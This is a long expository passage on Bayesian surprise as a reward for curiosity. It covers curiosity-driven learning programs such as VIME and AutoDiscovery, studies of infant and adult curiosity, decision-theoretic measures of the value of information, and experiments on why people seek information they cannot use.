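One cause is forgetting. If old observations fade so that the estimate always depends on about the last twenty, the random light gives a reward of about 0.026 nats per observation, however long the program has been watching. After a thousand observations, that is about fifty times the reward a program with perfect memory would get. The surveillance camera described earlier needs to forget to stay sensitive to change, but the same feature would make it a poor guide to what is worth learning.

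A learner can also keep earning reward from noise if it fails to generalise. Suppose a program watches television snow and keeps a separate estimate for each picture of whether a click will follow. The same picture almost never appears twice, so the program treats every frame as new, and each one yields 0.19 nats of reward. A program with one estimate for all snow would soon earn almost no reward.

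The reward may also be hard to measure. Some programs estimate learning progress by comparing their average error over two stretches of time. If a light is green 90% of the time and the program has already learned this, its average Shannon surprise still varies by chance. The difference between two averages of twenty looks is typically about 0.2 nats, as much as the belief change from a first look at a new light. These false gains and losses cancel out only in the long run. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that refines hypotheses written in ordinary language. Because of estimation problems, a reward for learning progress did worse there than one for prediction error.

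### Compression progress

In 2008, Schmidhuber based curiosity on data compression instead of belief. The learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Each time it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.

A learner that treats 1,000 coin tosses as random needs 1,000 bits to record them. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, and the learner notices the pattern and can state the rule in, say, 20 bits, it earns 980 bits of reward, but only once. Sitting in the dark earns it nothing because its record is already as short as it can be. Schmidhuber argues that this lack of reward makes darkness boring, and that television static is boring too because no shorter record of it exists.

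Unlike Bayesian surprise, compression progress does not require a new observation. An ideal Bayesian observer has already given every hypothesis its proper probability, so reviewing old data does not change its beliefs. Schmidhuber's learner has limited computing power, so it may find a pattern in data years after recording them. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gave physicists a short description of the many falling objects they had already seen.

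Compression progress partly addresses the objection, raised in earlier sections, that Bayesian surprise cannot reveal a missing hypothesis, because it rewards a learner for finding one. But it doesn't guide the learner's search, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that no general method can find the shortest description of given data.

### VIME

A learner can count how often each action leads to each state in a world with ten states, but a robot has too many possible states for this. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking machine whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Even if each number had only ten levels, a table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

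VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, replaces the table with a neural network that predicts the next state. The network holds a Gaussian belief about each of its weights, with a mean and a standard deviation. The learner's total reward is

total reward = task reward + η × KL(new beliefs‖old beliefs)

The second term is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for going where there is something to learn, and η sets its weight.

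The exact posterior over thousands of weights is out of reach, so VIME uses a variational approximation and takes a single optimisation step for each observation. For the means of the weights, the bonus from a full step is then approximately

½ Σ σ²g²

where σ is the standard deviation of the belief about a weight and g is how steeply the prediction error changes with that weight. Random noise keeps g large, so the bonus for noise falls only if σ shrinks with experience. A weight with σ = 0.5 and g = 2 adds 0.5 nats. Once σ has fallen to 0.05, the same g adds only 0.005. If the approximation leaves σ too large, noise keeps paying.

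VIME also divides each bonus by the typical size of recent ones. This keeps the bonuses on a steady scale but partly undoes their decline, because the ratios stay the same if every bonus halves. A learner that can watch only a random light could therefore keep receiving a sizeable bonus for it.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated tasks with very rare rewards. Depending on the task, the learner received a reward only when a car escaped from a valley, a pole pointed upwards, or a running machine moved five units forward. Learners that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached these goals. VIME did significantly better, based on the median of ten runs.

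They also related the bonus to compression progress. If beliefs are exact, recoding the whole record with the new beliefs saves KL(old beliefs‖new beliefs) bits, which is the prior-weighted form. They tried both directions of the KL divergence as the bonus and found no significant difference, as expected for small updates.

A simpler method soon did about as well. It sorts similar states into groups and gives a larger bonus for states in less-visited groups, so it rewards novelty without needing beliefs. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), this method matched VIME on the car task, did better on a swimming and gathering task, and did worse on the running machine. Much of VIME's advantage over random movement may therefore come from exploring systematically, whatever the bonus measures. However, these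 tasks contain nothing like the random light, so they do not test the main reason for preferring belief change.

Later work applied VIME's bonus in new settings. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) computes it from a compact description of the state that the program learns for itself, and *Combining Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Information Gain to Solve Extensive Games* (2021) uses it in games whose workings the players do not know. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a more recent system, SENSEI, which learns a model of its world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain.

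### Where infants look

Infants also need to avoid getting stuck on noise. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events might spend their time on things no one can learn, such as the pattern of raindrops. Schmidhuber likewise describes a growing infant as bored both by what it understands well and by what it does not understand at all.

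In two experiments reported in *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events and used a model of an ideal learner to calculate the Shannon surprise of each event. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very improbable. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence of similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults.

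Simple models of belief change do not predict that infants lose interest in very improbable events. For a learner that counts events, Bayesian surprise rises with Shannon surprise at any given level of experience, so if infants seek belief change, the most improbable events should hold their attention longest. Belief change fits the result only if very improbable events teach infants little. This could happen if infants treat such events as noise, much as an adult would disregard a bathroom scale that shows 900 kilograms. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants try to take in information at a moderate rate, which might reflect a limit on how fast they can process it rather than how much there is to learn.

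Francesco Poli and colleagues tested belief change more directly in 2020. They also used an ideal learner, but calculated how much each event in a sequence changed the learner's beliefs. Infants were more likely to look away as this information gain fell.

*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* used the same kind of model to test whether infants also learn when information is likely to come. Eye-trackers recorded infants watching many sequences, each with its most useful information in the first few trials. An infant who had noticed this should look longer at the start of a new sequence and look away more readily later in it. The paper concludes that infants learn to discount the less relevant evidence. If so, the same event can cause a smaller update in an experienced infant than in a newcomer, and a model with fixed learning rules will overestimate that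 update.

### What people say they are curious about

Looking times show what holds attention, but adults can also report how curious they feel. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo asked 101 adults to watch miners dig in two mines, which produced either gold or rocks. On 30% of the 50 trials, a bandit stole the gold and left only rocks. After each result, participants rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had come. A second experiment repeated this with 99 people, using sequences of choices made by participants in an earlier study.

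The researchers used a Bayesian model to calculate several possible causes of curiosity on each trial. Surprise was the gap between the actual and expected results, calculated both with and without allowing for the bandit. They also calculated how uncertain an ideal learner would be about the mine, and how much that learner could expect to learn about the bandit and about the mine from being told whether the bandit had come. The table shows how much of the variation in curiosity each one explained on its own.

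| Possible cause | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, allowing for the bandit | 0.1% | 5%, in the wrong direction |
| Surprise, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |
| Expected information gain about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Expected information gain about the mine | 31% | 22% |

The two kinds of expected gain together explained 32.5% of the variation in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Adding surprise and uncertainty raised these figures only to 33% and 31%. Surprise still made a small separate contribution in both experiments.

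The expected gain about the bandit mostly separates rocks from gold. When a mine produces gold, the bandit cannot have come, so the expected gain is zero. When it produces rocks, the expected gain is 0.68 nats for a mine known to yield gold 70% of the time and 0.66 nats for one that yields it 30% of the time. This predictor's success therefore shows largely that people are not curious about questions they can already answer.

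Expected gain about the mine is a better test. It is also zero after gold, but after rocks it is several times larger for the good mine than for the bad one, because a real failure would reveal more about a mine that usually succeeds. It predicted curiosity best in the first experiment but not in the second. *A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity*, a larger follow-up, found that the curiosity of 848 adults depended most on what they could learn about the immediate question and less on surprise or the broader goal. Another study of 310 people found that this sensitivity to the immediate question was stronger in adults than in children aged five to nine.

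These studies support expected information gain as a predictor of curiosity, but they did not test realised Bayesian surprise, the quantity that Storck's program and VIME turn into reward. Participants also could not look for the bandit, so their ratings may not match what people would do to find out. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024) argue in their commentary *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* that the evidence for signs of useful learning as triggers of curiosity is stronger than the evidence for novelty.

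### Programs that look for surprising results

AutoDiscovery, the program described earlier that tests hypotheses about a dataset, applies the same kind of reward to scientific research. Its learner is a language model, and its observations are the results of running analysis code.

The program arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on the results along its branch. To decide which branch to extend, it adds two numbers for each candidate:

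score = share of surprising results in the branch + C × √(2 log N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number to its parent, and C sets how strongly the program favours rarely visited branches. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 14 visits. A branch with six surprises in 12 visits scores 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16, while a branch with no surprises in two visits scores 0 + 1.62 = 1.62. The program therefore tries the second branch next, but will drop it if further visits produce no surprises.

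Agarwal and colleagues ran this search on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods using the same reward, and came first on 17 of the datasets.

They also compared Bayesian surprise with rewards based on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses. The two-thirds agreement with human raters reported earlier held only for hypotheses that the search found using Bayesian surprise. With the other rewards, agreement was between 11% and 21%. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they were people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field, recruited online. Those who knew the subject well agreed with the program about as often as those who did not.

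Surprise made no difference to whether people found the results worthwhile. Raters judged about three quarters of the hypotheses interesting and nearly four fifths useful, whichever reward had guided the search. Most of the surprises came from hypotheses that the model had rated as probably true and the data then contradicted. A program that invents its own hypotheses can therefore get a lot of reward by proposing plausible claims that turn out to be false, which may not be the discoveries a scientist most wants.

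The noise problem may also return in a new form. If a program tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about 25 will pass by chance, and each can change the model's beliefs. An ideal observer would allow for these false positives, but language models seem to give too much weight to recent input. In one check, a model assigned a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it was given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it assigned 0.51, about the value expected without any prior belief. AutoDiscovery's pooling of answers raised the figure to 0.74, but pooling is close to a plain average and does not account for the strength of the evidence.

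Previous results already implied some of the program's surprising findings. In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked specialists in neuroscience and social science to judge hypotheses, each alongside the five most similar earlier findings. The specialists thought that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of the 44 surprising results in neuroscience and eight of the 32 in social science.

Correcting the reward to allow for earlier findings did not help the search find more real surprises. The program kept proposing similar hypotheses. The search improved only when the researchers changed which hypotheses it tested. The new version skips any hypothesis whose prior moves by more than 0.2 when the model is shown earlier results, since those results probably already imply the answer. It also removes near-duplicates and favours hypotheses unlike those already tested. Together, these changes produced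 about 31% more surprises that earlier results had not implied.

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, count AutoDiscovery among the few language-model systems that choose actions based on what they expect to learn. They note that it stores its results in the search tree without updating the model itself, and that people still supply the datasets. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to a lasting belief with a program that keeps an explicit, uncertain estimate of how good each hypothesis is. The program needed fewer trials than those that relied on a record of past results, but Wu, Yu and colleagues have tested it only on finding the best value of mathematical functions, where the right answer is known and the program does not have to decide which questions are worth asking.

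## What a change of belief is worth in a decision

People who pay for a medical test or a market survey usually want it to help them make a decision. Decision theorists therefore value information by how much it improves the decision on average, which they call its instrumental value. Rewarding a change of belief, by contrast, means valuing learning regardless of its use.

Suppose an observer who thinks the two types of coin are equally likely wins a prize of 1 for naming the type correctly. Without a toss, either guess wins half the time. With one toss, the best plan is to name type A after heads and type B, the fair coin, after tails. This plan wins if a type A coin lands heads (probability 0.45) or a type B coin lands tails (probability 0.25). The chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the toss is worth 0.2.

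The same toss is worth nothing to an observer who starts 90% sure of type A. Heads would raise that belief to 94.2% and tails would lower it to 64.3%, so type A remains the best guess either way. Tails would cause 0.344 bits of Bayesian surprise without improving the guess.

Two tosses together are worth 0.016 to this observer, although neither is worth anything alone. Two tails in a row lower the belief in type A to 26%, which makes type B the better answer. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls observations like these complements, because each is worth more to someone who already has the other. For the observer with even odds, the tosses are substitutes, because the first is worth 0.2 and the second adds only 0.08.

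### Free information

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Torsell (2024) writes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

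The proof is short. Someone who decides now has to pick one action to cover every possible result D. Someone who looks first can still take that action whatever happens, but can also choose a different one for each result. Therefore

Σ P(D) maxₐ E[u(a)|D] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(D) E[u(a)|D]

Looking at the evidence before deciding has a higher expected utility than deciding now if any possible result would make another action better than the planned one.

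Good's theorem is about averages, so a particular observation can still do harm. An observer who would have correctly named type B might see heads and switch to type A. The theorem also assumes that the observer updates by Bayes' rule and that looking does not affect how the actions turn out. A card player may lose by peeking at the next card if the opponent notices. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers the conclusion clearly false without such restrictions.

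Even where the theorem holds, it does not imply that an observation with more bits is worth more. To conclude that, we need to know whether there is a decision for which bits are the right unit of value.

### Which measures match a decision

The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, start from a formula for belief change and ask whether it equals the value of news in some decision. They value the news after it has arrived. If q is the prior and p the posterior, then

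value of news = E_p[u(best action under p)] − E_p[u(best action under q)]

Both averages use the posterior, so the formula compares the new choice with the old one given what the person now believes. If utility is measured in money, the result is the most the person could have paid for the news without regretting it. For the observer who was 90% sure of type A, the value after tails is zero because the new choice is the same as the old one.

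Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it equals this value in at least one decision problem. They proved that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves beliefs unchanged scores zero.
- No news scores less than zero.
- The expected total score of two observations does not depend on their order.

The third condition, that the total expected value of two observations doesn't depend on their order, follows from how each observation is valued. If V(q) is the best expected utility available with belief q, the expected value of an observation is the average V afterwards minus V before. When the values of two successive observations are added, the average V after the first cancels. The total is the average V after both minus V before either, which is the same in either order.

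Each valid measure has a matching measure of uncertainty H, which is how much utility a person expects to lose by not knowing the truth. The expected score of any observation equals the expected fall in H. Any H will do if it is zero at certainty and concave, meaning that a mixture of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. The matching measure of information is the Bregman divergence of H. For two hypotheses, with p and q as the beliefs in the first, it is

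d(p,q) = H(q) − H(p) + H′(q) × (p − q)

where H′(q) is the slope of H at the prior. The first two terms give the fall in uncertainty, which can be negative. The last term averages zero, because an observer expects the posterior to equal the prior on average. Geometrically, d is the gap at p between the curve H and the straight line that touches it at q. A concave curve never rises above such a line, so the gap is never negative.

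If H is entropy, the fall in uncertainty is specific information and d is specific surprise, the two scores that DeWeese and Meister compared. Every decision also has one score that can be negative and one that cannot. In the guessing game, for the observer who was 90% sure, tails changes the chance of a correct guess by −0.257, from 0.9 to 0.643, but the value of the news is zero. Heads raises the chance by 0.042, and the average of the two changes, weighted by how often they happen, is also zero.

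### The logarithmic scoring rule

A scoring rule rates forecasters by the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports the distribution a scores log a(M) if hypothesis M is true. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who gave the truth a probability of 50% scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity.

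The rule is proper, meaning that honest forecasters expect to do best. If someone's true belief is p, the expected score of a report a is

Σ p log a = −H(p) − KL(p‖a)

The KL divergence is zero only when the report matches the belief, so that is the best report. After news that changes the belief from q to p, the best report changes from q to p too. The value of the news is then

Σ p log p − Σ p log q = KL(p‖q)

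After tails, the observer who was 90% sure of type A expects to score −1.284 by keeping the old report and −0.940 by switching to the new one. The difference, 0.344 bits, is the posterior-weighted form of Bayesian surprise.

Few people are paid by this rule, but some bets have the same structure, as John Kelly showed in 1956. Suppose a bettor divides all their money between type A and type B, and gets back double whatever they put on the correct type. When the types are equally likely, the best split is half and half, which leaves the money unchanged. After tails, the best split is one sixth on A and five sixths on B. The bettor then ends up with either a third or five thirds of the original sum, and the expected gain is 0.350 doublings, equal to the surprise in bits. A bettor who sees one toss before every such bet and reinvests everything will double their money about once every seven bets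 in the long run.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) considers both the epistemic and the practical value of evidence. For someone who cares only about accurate beliefs, an accuracy score can replace the payoff, and the "action" is choosing what to believe.

### Why the prior-weighted form fails

No decision problem gives the prior-weighted form, because the second derivative of that form with respect to the posterior p depends on the prior q. In a decision problem, the old action's expected utility under the posterior is an average of fixed payoffs with weights p, so it is linear in p. Any curvature in the value of news must therefore come from V(p), which does not involve the prior. The second derivative at a given p must then be the same for every q.

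For two hypotheses and natural logarithms, the second derivatives are

- KL(posterior‖prior): 1/p + 1/(1 − p)
- KL(prior‖posterior): q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)²

For a binary hypothesis with prior probability q and posterior probability p, the second derivative of KL(p‖q) with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which does not depend on the prior. If the divergence is taken in the other direction, as KL(q‖p), the second derivative is q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², which varies with the prior. At a posterior of 0.8, the first derivative expression equals 6.25 for any prior, while the second equals 13.3 for a prior of 0.5 and 3.9 for a prior of 0.9.

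The failure shows up when an observer starts from even odds and sees two tosses. The expected prior-weighted surprise is 0.305 bits if the observer updates after each toss, but 0.366 bits if they update once at the end. The final belief is the same either way, so the number of updates can't change the value of a decision made after both tosses. The expected posterior-weighted surprise is 0.268 bits in both cases.

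The prior-weighted form is also a Bregman divergence, but with the prior and posterior swapped. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it is how much score the observer, before receiving the news, would have expected to lose by reporting the posterior instead of the prior. This quantity is meaningful, but it is not the value of the news to someone who believes it.

| Measure | Never negative | Same expected total in any order | A decision that gives it |
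|---|---|---|---|
| KL(posterior‖prior) | Yes | Yes | Reporting beliefs for a logarithmic score |
| Squared change in belief | Yes | Yes | Reporting beliefs for a squared-error score |
| Specific information | No | Yes | None |
| KL(prior‖posterior) | Yes | No | None |
| Total variation | Yes | No | None |

Total variation fails because it is a metric, a distance in the ordinary sense, and Frankel and Kamenica proved that no metric is valid. They also showed that, among payments for information that are never negative and are zero for no news, valid measures are the only ones that never reward delay. An invalid measure can reward it. Suppose a buyer starts from even odds and pays an informant the absolute change in the buyer's belief in type A. The informant can expect 0.28 for delivering two tosses together but 0.36 for delivering them one at a time, and so has a reason to hold results back.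 *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) extends the link between Bregman divergences and decisions to data pricing.

### One measure among many

Every concave H that is zero at certainty gives a valid measure, so decision theory rules out some measures but does not single out Bayesian surprise. The valid measures differ in the stakes they assume.

Frankel and Kamenica show what a change of belief is worth by breaking decisions into simple ones. Suppose a ticket costs r and pays 1 if the coin is type A. It is worth buying only if the belief in type A is above r. News therefore matters only if it moves the belief across that cutoff, and its value is then the distance from the cutoff to the new belief. The observer who is 90% sure would buy a ticket at 0.8. After tails, the ticket is worth only 0.643, so the observer would decline it and save 0.157.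 Since tails has a probability of 0.14, the toss that was worth nothing in the guessing game is worth 0.022 here.

With two hypotheses, every decision problem is equivalent to a collection of such tickets. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that every observation is worth at least as much in one problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision. For example, every observation is worth at least as much to an observer who has to guess the coin and also decide about the ticket as to one who only has to guess the coin.

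If cutoffs of all sizes are equally common, the value of news is proportional to the squared change in belief. For the value to equal the posterior-weighted KL divergence, the density of cutoffs at r has to be 1/[r(1 − r)]. Cutoffs near 0.99 are then about 25 times as common as cutoffs near 0.5, and the total number of cutoffs is infinite. Bayesian surprise therefore suits a decision-maker for whom the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters a lot, such as a bettor who reinvests everything and would be ruined by a confident mistake. It is much less suitable for someone with one bounded prize. Frankel and Kamenica note that entropy cannot be the cost of uncertainty in any problem where every payoff is finite.

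### Four cards

Psychologists have tested which measure guides people when they choose a question. Peter Wason devised the best-known task in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

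Wason thought the right answer was E and 7, because only these cards could prove the rule false. Most people choose E, but far more choose 4 than 7. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that this pattern is sensible for someone who wants to learn as much as possible. In their model, the participant compares the hypothesis that the rule holds with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated.

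The table uses a later version of the model, with the settings from *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition* by Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018). In these settings, the two hypotheses are equally likely, 22% of cards have a vowel, and 27% have an even number. Probability gain is the expected increase in the chance of picking the right hypothesis. The last column shows how often participants chose each card in the studies that Oaksford and Chater pooled.

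| Card | Expected information gain, in bits | Probability gain | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.526 | 0.365 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.297 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 25% |
| K | 0.058 | 0.103 | 16% |

The 4 card is informative because a vowel on its back is much more likely if the rule holds (81%) than if letters and numbers are unrelated (22%). A vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, but the chance of finding one is only 11%.

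This depends on vowels and even numbers being rare. If half the cards had vowels and 60% had even numbers, the 7 would yield 0.311 bits and the 4 would yield 0.093, and Wason's answer would be right. Oaksford and Chater assume rarity because it holds for most everyday rules, such as "ravens are black", but half of all whole numbers are even. The model works only if participants habitually assume rarity and do so even in a puzzle where it does not strictly apply.

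Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that Oaksford and Chater's account of the selection task was normatively incorrect and could not explain some of the data, while Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater's reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), modified the model to fit the disputed data. To meet the normative objection, it proposed using the expected KL divergence, which always equals the expected fall in entropy. KL divergence also avoids an awkward feature of entropy, which stays the same when an observation moves belief from 25% to 75%. The Bayesian surprise of that observation is 0.79 bits.

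The selection task cannot show which measure people use, because both measures in the table rank the cards in the order people choose them, and Crupi and colleagues found the same for a wide range of others. People may not be measuring information at all. *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task* includes relevance theory, which explains the choices by how people understand what they are told.

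### Which feature of the plankton?

In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) used a computer to search for situations in which rival measures disagree most. Students in San Diego learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species, with species a making up 70% of the pictures. Each picture had two features, each with two possible forms, such as a yellow or black eye and a light or dark claw. The students practiced with immediate feedback until they had almost mastered the task, which typically took 700 to 1,100 trials. The experimenters then hid both features and let the students uncover only one before answering.

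In the first condition, one form of feature F never occurs in species a but occurs in 24% of species b. Seeing that form proves that the specimen is species b, and this happens 7.2% of the time. Otherwise species a remains the better guess. Feature F therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 77.2%. One form of feature G occurs in 57% of species a and never in species b. It appears 39.9% of the time and proves that the specimen is species a, which the student would have guessed anyway. The other form leaves the odds almost even, with species a just ahead. Feature G therefore never changes the best guess, even though it gives 0.280 bits on average, about twice as much as F's 0.135.

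Of the students who learned by experience, 82% preferred F. The table shows the results for all four conditions. F has the higher probability gain in every condition, but the experimenters made G score higher on the measure in the second column. "Impact" is the sum of the absolute changes in belief. The last column is for students who read the percentages instead of learning them from examples.

| Condition | Measure that favours G | Chose F after experience | Chose F after reading percentages |
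|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information gain | 82% | 27% |
| 2 | Impact | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | Impact | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | Chance of certainty | 97% | 58% |

A further experiment tested the limits of this preference. When two features had the same probability gain, only 12 of 22 students preferred the one that also had more information gain and a chance of certainty. When F had only a small advantage in probability gain, eight of nine still chose it. When G could give a certain answer and F no longer could, the preference weakened, but 14 of 20 still chose F.

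These results are evidence against expected information gain as a general account of how people choose questions, but they do not show that people misjudge information. The students had spent hours trying to name the right species, and in that task the instrumental value of a question is its probability gain. Their task was like that of the observer who wins a prize for naming the coin, and they mostly ignored information that could not improve their answer.

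The reversal among students who read percentages is harder to explain. Many of them had just done the plankton task, and the second task presented the same probabilities as facts about aliens, yet their choices in one version did not predict their choices in the other. In every condition, most preferred the feature with more information gain, but in the last two the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance.

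### A family of entropies

Crupi and colleagues looked for one measure that would fit all these tasks. They used a family of entropies that B. D. Sharma and D. P. Mittal had introduced in 1975:

H = [1 − (Σ pʳ)^((t−1)/(r−1))] / (t − 1)

The order, r, sets how little weight the measure gives to unlikely hypotheses. The degree, t, sets how much credit it gives for getting close to certainty. Four well-known entropies are members or limits of the family. The last column shows the expected fall in each entropy when the observer who is 90% sure of type A sees one toss.

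| Entropy | Order | Degree | What it measures | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley | 0 | 1 | Log of the number of hypotheses still possible | 0 |
| Shannon | 1 | 1 | Average Shannon surprise | 0.062 bits |
| Quadratic | 2 | 2 | Chance that two random draws differ | 0.022 |
| Error | Infinite | 2 | Chance that the best guess is wrong | 0 |

Hartley entropy falls only when an observation rules out a possibility. This is close to Wason's view of his card selection task, in which the cards worth turning over are those that could falsify the rule. Error entropy is the probability that the best guess is wrong, and the amount an observation is expected to reduce it is called probability gain.

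An entropy in the family is concave if t is at least 2 − 1/r. By Frankel and Kamenica's theorem, each such entropy is the cost of uncertainty in some decision. If t is smaller, the expected fall in entropy can be negative, so a person who followed the measure would sometimes pay to avoid a free test even if the test did nothing but provide information, contrary to Good's theorem.

Probability gain did well on the plankton, but it fails in a guessing game where players identify one face among, for example, 20 by asking yes-or-no questions. Any question with an uncertain answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/20 to 2/20 on average, so all such questions are equally good by that measure. People prefer questions that split the faces about evenly. Shannon entropy explains this preference, since an even split gives 1 bit and a question that singles out one face gives only 0.29 bits.

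Probability gain also fails to match people's judgments in a medical study that Jonathan Baron and colleagues published in 1988. Participants read about three possible diseases with probabilities of 64%, 24% and 12%. One test had a 32% chance of proving that the patient had the first disease, and otherwise left it the most likely at 47%. The first disease is the best guess either way, so the test's probability gain is zero, the same as for a second, completely uninformative test. Participants gave the first test an average usefulness of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second 0.09. The first test yields about 0.26 bits by Shannon's measure.

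Crupi and colleagues suggest a compromise with an order of about 10 and a degree of 1.9, which lies exactly on the line where entropies become concave. It behaves much like probability gain but also assigns some value to ruling out less likely hypotheses. It is consistent with the results for the cards, plankton, faces and medical tests, but not with those from experiments in which people read percentages. Those results fit Shannon entropy and other measures, including some that put much more weight on reaching certainty.

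A formula with two adjustable numbers has a good chance of fitting a few majority choices, and the analysis covered only eight comparisons for the plankton and 13 for the written percentages. It also used group results, so it cannot show whether each person follows a compromise or whether some people follow probability gain and others information gain. Crupi and colleagues knew of no study that had tested for such differences between individuals.

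## Why people want information they cannot use

Pigeons will give up half their food to find out sooner whether any is coming. *Information Seeking as Chasing Anticipated Prediction Errors* (Zhu, Xiang and Ludvig, 2017) describes experiments in which one option always brings food after a delay, while another brings the same food after the same delay only half the time. Pigeons reliably choose the poorer option if a signal shows immediately whether food is coming, even though they can do nothing with the signal except wait.

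Information is non-instrumental if it cannot change any decision or payoff, yet animals and people give up rewards to get it. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews such preferences in rats, mice, monkeys, starlings and people. Pigeons and starlings choose advance news of an outcome even when that option yields only a fifth as much reward. Bayesian surprise measures how much beliefs change, whether or not the change is useful, so perhaps animals and people value the change of belief itself.

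### Paying to know early

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) measured how much people would pay for information they could not use. In each trial, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for the result, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants could choose cards whose majority colour revealed the result, or cards with random colours. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from a win. At the highest price, choosing the informative cards lowered a participant's expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

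In a study by Bennett and colleagues, forty people chose the informative cards in 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They bought information less often as its price rose. When the cards were free, they chose the informative ones far more than half the time, although a person who cared only about money would have had no preference. The evidence from the paid trials is less direct, because the study tested whether people bought information more often than never, and a few careless key presses could produce that result.

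Their comparison of two models is more convincing. In the first, information was worth only the money it could bring. The second added a penalty for time spent in uncertainty, and the size of the penalty varied from person to person. The penalty model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, and it still fitted better overall when the researchers left out the free trials.

However, the informative cards revealed the result earlier than the random ones and spread it over several steps. Someone who dislikes waiting in uncertainty would choose them, but so would someone who enjoys watching a result take shape. In a second experiment with 40 other people, the cards turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Participants chose the informative cards less often when the cards turned more slowly. Since the number of steps stayed the same, this suggests that time in uncertainty matters, but the effect of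 speed was much smaller than the effect of price.

### A preference for early or late news

Standard expected utility theory accounts for neither motive, because it assumes that people care only about the final outcome and so are indifferent to when the news arrives. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed the first model that allows a preference for early or late news. *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2022) sets out their model in a simple form.

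Suppose a person has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. They judge when to learn the result by the average of u(x), where x is the chance of winning they might hold tomorrow. If they learn the result tomorrow, x will be either 1 or 0, so the average is half of u(1) plus half of u(0), or 0.5. If they learn it later, x will still be 0.5 tomorrow, so the value is u(0.5). With u(x) = x², waiting is worth 0.25 and the person prefers to learn early, while with u(x) = √x, waiting is worth about 0.71 and they prefer to wait. If u is a straight line, the timing makes no difference.

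The model describes a preference but not its cause. In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy added feelings such as anxiety, in a model where people get utility from what they expect as well as from what happens. If beliefs themselves provide utility, researchers can ask which features of a sequence of beliefs people enjoy.

### Suspense and surprise in a match

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, use this approach to explain why people watch sport and read mystery novels. They write μₜ for the probability of an outcome at time t and define

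surprise = u[Σ (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²]

suspense = u[E Σ (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²]

The sums run over the possible outcomes, and u is an increasing, concave function. Surprise depends on how far the belief has just moved, and suspense on how far it is likely to move next. In the main version, u is a square root, so surprise is the straight-line distance between the previous and current beliefs, and suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief.

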